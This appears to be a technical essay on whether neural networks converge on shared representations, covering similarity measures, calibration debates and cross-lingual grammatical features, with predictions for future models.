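In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on the same statistical model of reality. They reason that pictures and captions are partial records of the same world, so a network that models either well enough also models that world. The hypothesis is named after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. They add that larger networks are more likely to reach the best solution, if there is one, and that networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

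They also derive convergence for an idealised learner that has to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data, it gives observations a and b representations whose dot product is

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together and c is a constant. If "bread" and "butter" each occur in 1% of passages and occur together in 0.1%, the ratio is 0.001/0.0001, or 10, and its logarithm is 2.3. If German speakers mention "Brot" and "Butter" equally often, a German learner arrives at the same number.

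The derivation assumes that every event has exactly one description in each medium. Languages don't meet this condition. Turkish "o", for example, can mean "he", "she" or "it". Huh and colleagues expect incomplete descriptions to converge only as far as they contain the same information. The argument also concerns events in the world, so it gives us reason to expect shared meanings but little reason to expect shared grammatical gender.

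Cao and Yamins (2024) use the name "contravariance principle" for the idea that harder tasks leave fewer solutions. Many different rules will choose the correct verb form after "The key", but far fewer will also choose it after "The key to the cabinets that she lost". Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems about pairs of networks that solve the same hard task in *Contravariance Theory*. If a linear mapping converts one network's activity into the other's in two successive layers, the individual units that the task requires must match as well. For example, if a layer has 100 units and no network of that design can solve the task with fewer than 80 of them, at least 80 units match. Another theorem shows that if the networks match linearly in the last layer, they also match linearly in the earlier ones.

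These theorems apply only to networks with few spare units, and large language models probably have many. Predicting English is also a different task from predicting German, so the theorems don't directly cover two monolingual models.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth starts from the structure of the world instead. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), is partly that most systems have compact summaries useful for prediction. For example, you can predict whether a kettle will burn you from the water's temperature, without knowing the position of every molecule. The rest of the hypothesis is that ordinary human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones. If this is true, Wentworth expects AI alignment to become much simpler. Wentworth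 also proposes the idea as a foundation for a theory of language.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent can always translate a concept into another agent's terms. The concept has to account for the connections between different parts of the observations, and each part must be enough to recover it. Grammatical number in Spanish comes close to meeting these conditions. In "las llaves viejas están" ("the old keys are"), a reader can tell from the article, noun, adjective or verb alone that the phrase is plural. Once the reader knows the phrase is plural, one word's ending adds little information about the number of the others. Repeated marking is therefore a reason to expect models to have a feature for number. French gender also comes close to meeting the conditions, but only within French text, so a guarantee for two models of French wouldn't extend to a model of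 German.

*Natural Abstractions*, a critical summary of Wentworth's programme, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the mathematical account of what those abstractions are. Systems could learn similar abstractions even if the mathematical account is wrong. Differences between languages suggest some caution about whether they do. People have nearly identical brains and live in the same world, but English speakers have to mark nouns as singular or plural and Chinese speakers mostly don't.

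### Nearest-neighbour overlap

To test these hypotheses, researchers need to compare models that have no common coordinates. Huh and colleagues used nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, such as a sentence, they found the k items closest to it in each model and calculated the fraction that the two models shared. They then averaged this fraction over all items. If an item's three nearest neighbours are {a, b, c} in one model and {b, c, d} in the other, its overlap is 2/3. With 100 other items to choose from, two unrelated models would have an average overlap of 0.03, because each neighbour in the first model has 3 chances in 100 of being a neighbour in the second. Unlike CKA, this measure depends only on which items are closest, not how close they are.

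Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia by measuring how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the models shared. Language models that predicted text better also matched the vision models better, but the overlap only reached 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 out of ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

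### Does the trend survive a correction for model size?

Raw similarity scores can rise with model size even when nothing else changes. The average CKA for shuffled pairs, by a standard result that Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) use in *From Plato to Aristotle*, is

√(d₁d₂) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of items and d₁ and d₂ are the models' effective dimensions, roughly how many directions their states vary along. With 1,024 items and 100 effective dimensions in each model, unrelated models would score about 0.10. With 400 dimensions they would score 0.39. Depth adds to the problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

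Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both with null calibration. They shuffle the pairs many times, repeat the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best layers, and find a threshold t that shuffled pairs exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(s − t) / (1 − t),

where s is the raw score, or zero if s is below t. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.27, so the apparent improvement disappears.

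Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on local neighbourhoods (which items are near which) but not on the overall arrangement of items. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

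You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. They therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counted the links that two models' trees had in common. This overlap also rose with model capability after calibration. They then gave less credit for a common neighbour or link when its length differed between the models:

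weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two lengths, each divided by a typical distance in its own model, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. A 10% difference in length leaves a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost nothing when τ is 0.01. At τ = 0.1, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for tree links. The trend with capability also flattened at stricter settings. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on exact distances.

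The tree captures less global structure than it appears to. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models. The other links also overlapped more than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of models, but the overlap was not clearly greater in larger models.

Shi and colleagues also question whether Gröger and colleagues have ruled out global convergence. Searching for the best layers and then calibrating can remove a trend, because the threshold depends on the layers with the highest effective dimension. Calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the original LLaMA models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia models. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any of the four model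 families they studied. But omitting a step that trims extreme values did reverse it for the BLOOMZ models, and the same happened with nearest-neighbour overlap. A trend that depends this much on preprocessing is not yet a good basis for predicting what larger models will share.

### Larger collections of items

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, which is a loose standard. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the number of neighbours at ten but increased the collection to 15 million captioned pictures, so the neighbours were the nearest one in 1.5 million. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they used the nearest 1% at every size, the overlap remained stable. In a small collection, a picture of a car and its caption may both have other cars as neighbours. In a large one, the picture's nearest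 neighbour may show a car in the same pose, while the caption's may describe a car of the same make.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the finer scale of comparison. But a finer scale can lower the score only if the models represent the items differently, because identical representations would give the same neighbours at any scale. In the larger collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions raised the score only up to about 100 to 250 words.

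Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continued the trend that Huh and colleagues reported. The trend did not continue on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Guessing the newer models' average alignment for each one would have been more accurate than extending the old trend line. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. Excluding models with extra training for instructions or reasoning did not change the result.

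Even identical neighbourhoods would not prove that two models represent the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an old puzzle in philosophy. If a mental state occurs when someone sees a cow and also when they see a horse in the dark, what makes it stand for cows rather than for cows or dimly lit horses? Similarly, a feature that is active for "keys" could track grammatical number in one model and the idea of several things in another. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in a task. Interventions do this, but they still need test words that separate the possible meanings, such as "trousers", which is grammatically plural but can refer to a single item.

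### What does this mean for similarity between languages?

The high similarity between monolingual models is unlikely to be an artefact of model size. Using Zhou and colleagues' shuffled average of 0.17 as the threshold lowers the Goldfish models' CKA from 0.78 to (0.78 − 0.17)/(1 − 0.17), or 0.73. A proper threshold would be somewhat stricter, but most of the similarity would remain. The Goldfish models also have the same width and depth, and the researchers compared only the last layer, so they didn't inflate the score by searching for the best-matching layers. The rise in similarity with more training text is less certain, because training can change a model's effective dimension. Testing that trend would require a shuffled baseline for each amount of text.

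The size of the collection matters more for conclusions about grammar. Two sentences that differ only in number, such as "The key is old" and "The keys are old", are probably closer to each other than to almost anything else in a collection of news and encyclopaedia sentences. If the collection contains only one of them, a high overlap between English and German models can come entirely from similarities in topic. Zhou and colleagues' rotation usually found the correct translation, but the other candidates weren't chosen to differ from it only in grammar.

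A better test would compare each sentence with versions that differ in number, tense or who did what to whom, and check whether the models agree on which version is closest. If the English model places "The key was old" closest to "The key is old", the test would check whether the German model does the same with their translations. Agreement at this level of detail would be evidence of shared grammar or of very detailed shared meaning. Even a high CKA score for varied sentences can't provide that evidence.

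### Do larger models share more between languages?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, measured how many features Claude 3.5 Haiku shares across languages. They gave the model paragraphs in English and their French and Chinese translations. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. If 60 features are active in English, 50 in French and 30 in both, the ratio is 30/80, or 0.375. They compared the ratios for translations with those for unrelated paragraphs.

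Features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while more of those in the middle were shared across languages. The proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese, and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share a writing system.

The researchers also intervened on some of these features. When Claude had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, they suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features found with an English prompt. Claude then produced a synonym in the language of the question. The added features needed about four times their normal strength to change the answer, and the strength needed was similar in all three languages. However, the shared features promoted English words more directly than French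 or Chinese ones.

These results seem to conflict with those of Stańczak and colleagues, who found that the larger XLM-R shared fewer neurons across languages than the smaller one. But they looked at the last layer, where Anthropic also found little sharing. A larger model could separate its languages more clearly at the output while sharing more in its middle layers. Anthropic's result is harder to reconcile with that of Boguraev and colleagues, who found that size had no significant effect on how well grammatical directions transfer. Larger models may share more meanings but not more grammar. Anthropic's examples concern words and topics, and nobody has shown that the additional shared features are grammatical.

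Two models are also too few to establish a trend. The larger one presumably knew more French and Chinese, so its features may have overlapped more because it understood the translations better. The comparison also depends on which features the researchers extracted from each model, and work with sparse autoencoders has shown that the set of extracted features can be unstable. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and its successors may not have continued the pattern. The most useful follow-up would compare a series of models trained on the same mixture of languages, each much larger than the last, and score grammar and meaning separately.

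### Predictions for models trained on human text

Models are more likely to develop a shared feature for a distinction if it helps predict text, if words mark it openly, and if it recurs in many languages. Researchers can estimate how much a distinction helps prediction before they look inside a model. Suppose knowing the subject's number raises the probability of the right verb from 0.5 to 0.95. This reduces the training penalty by log(0.95/0.5), or 0.64. If such a case occurs once every 20 tokens, the average saving is 0.032 per token. If it occurs once every 10,000 tokens, the saving is only 0.00006, so training does much less to push the model toward learning the distinction.

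Stańczak and colleagues' results fit the idea that recurrence matters. Judging by the number of language pairs, they compared 37 languages for number, 28 for gender, 26 for tense, 25 for case, 18 for aspect and 15 for mood. The share of pairs with significant overlap fell in nearly the same order. The categories also differ in how many values they have and how much data was available, so recurrence may not be the cause. The prediction would fail if a capable multilingual model handled number agreement well in English, Turkish and Arabic, but a direction learned in any one of them had no effect in the other two. Boguraev and colleagues tested agreement only in Indo-European languages, so the prediction could still fail in this way.

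Features for meanings should be shared more widely than features for arbitrary forms. Number had more overlap than gender in Stańczak and colleagues' study, and Harrasse and colleagues found that the circuits for words like "the" remained largely specific to each language. Brinkmann and colleagues found a feature that was influential in all 15 of the languages with gender that they studied, which seems to contradict this prediction, but that feature might partly reflect whether a person is male or female. A stricter experiment would use only nouns for objects. If a single direction controlled the gender of "table" in French, German and Russian as reliably as another controlled number, meaning would matter less than this prediction assumes.

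Rare distinctions should more often have separate features for each language, or none. In BLOOM, the features for Hindi agreement, which can involve the object as well as the subject, had little in common with those for other languages. The models that Ármannsson and colleagues tested mostly failed on an Icelandic pattern of gender agreement, although it appeared in Icelandic text online. The dual would make a good test because the unrelated languages Arabic and Slovene both have it. If a direction learned from Arabic duals also produced the correct Slovene forms, rarity would be less of an obstacle than it now seems. Researchers would need to rule out a direction for the number two in general, which might simply make the model write "two".

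Typological distance should matter less as models grow, at least for meaning, though this is the least certain of the predictions. Anthropic found larger gains for languages with different alphabets, which supports it, but Boguraev and colleagues found that distance mattered slightly more in their larger models in some tests. The prediction would be wrong if, on Anthropic's measure, the English-Chinese pair fell further behind the English-French pair as models grew.

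Finally, a new model should preserve its predecessor's broad neighbourhoods better than its exact distances, and researchers will need to fit a new mapping before they can reuse a direction. The comparisons of vision and language models support the first prediction, and the rotations between Goldfish models show that a mapping can work. It would be worrying for safety if a new model handled number agreement perfectly but none of the old model's directions for number worked in it, even after researchers fitted a mapping on many singular and plural sentences. If transfer failed for something as simple as number, researchers would have little reason to trust a transferred monitor for deception.

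### What if models learn from something other than human text?

Most of this evidence comes from models trained on text written by people. Predictions based on it may not hold for models trained differently if the reason for sharing an abstraction no longer applies. The table gives the most plausible conjectures, not experimental results, about which predictions would still hold.

| Prediction | Synthetic text | Video | Reinforcement learning |
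|---|---|---|---|
| Common, useful distinctions get shared features | Yes, if the text covers many languages and keeps their grammar | Only for visible distinctions, such as one thing or several | Probably, if the model learned from text first |
| Meanings are shared more widely than forms | Yes | Yes, even more clearly | Yes, for meanings that affect the reward |
| Rare distinctions have separate features or none | Yes, unless developers deliberately add examples | Yes | Yes, unless the reward depends on them |
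| Distance between languages matters less in larger models | Probably, if the text includes many translations | No clear reason either way | No clear reason either way |
| Broad neighbourhoods carry over better than exact distances | Yes | Yes, but for broad categories only | Probably |

Synthetic text could make future models more alike. If many developers train on text from the same few models, the new models may inherit those models' categories, including any English influence on other languages. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may contribute to convergence. A feature that recurred in ten models trained on such synthetic text would be less impressive than one that recurred in ten models trained on independently written text. It would still help safety researchers, because their tools would carry over between models whatever the reason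 for the similarity.

Results from video so far favour broad categories. You and colleagues found significant overlap in all 143 pairs of video and text models, though the match again weakened when they required similar distances. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between video and text fell in larger collections, as it did with pictures. A video can show two dogs, but it contains no verb that has to agree with them, so a video model may have something like the meaning of the plural without any of the grammar. Video also can't easily show that an event happened last year rather than today. Huh and colleagues give an example that is even harder to film, the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech".

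Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the results of its actions, such as a correct answer to a mathematical problem. Developers usually apply it to a model that has already learned grammatical features from text, but the reward may not depend on those features. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering could drop plural endings from the reasoning without losing any reward, and its features for grammatical number might then gradually change. Researchers could detect such a change by testing, throughout this training, whether a direction that represents number in one language still does so in others.

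A theoretical result from Shi and colleagues suggests that a change of training objective might preserve the order of distances. They analysed two learners with the same underlying data but different objectives, in a model simple enough to solve exactly. With enough examples, the learners agreed on the full order in 94 of 96 runs, though the distances themselves still differed. However, both objectives required the learners to model the same relation, which reinforcement learning may not require.

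A system trained only by reinforcement learning, with no text, would be the least like the language models that the evidence comes from. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that do many tasks, because a specialised system can rely on shortcuts. A system trained without text wouldn't need verb agreement, but if it had to deal with many kinds of objects, it might still distinguish one from several. Finding that distinction there would be better evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than finding it in another language model, since the system couldn't have learned it from human writing.
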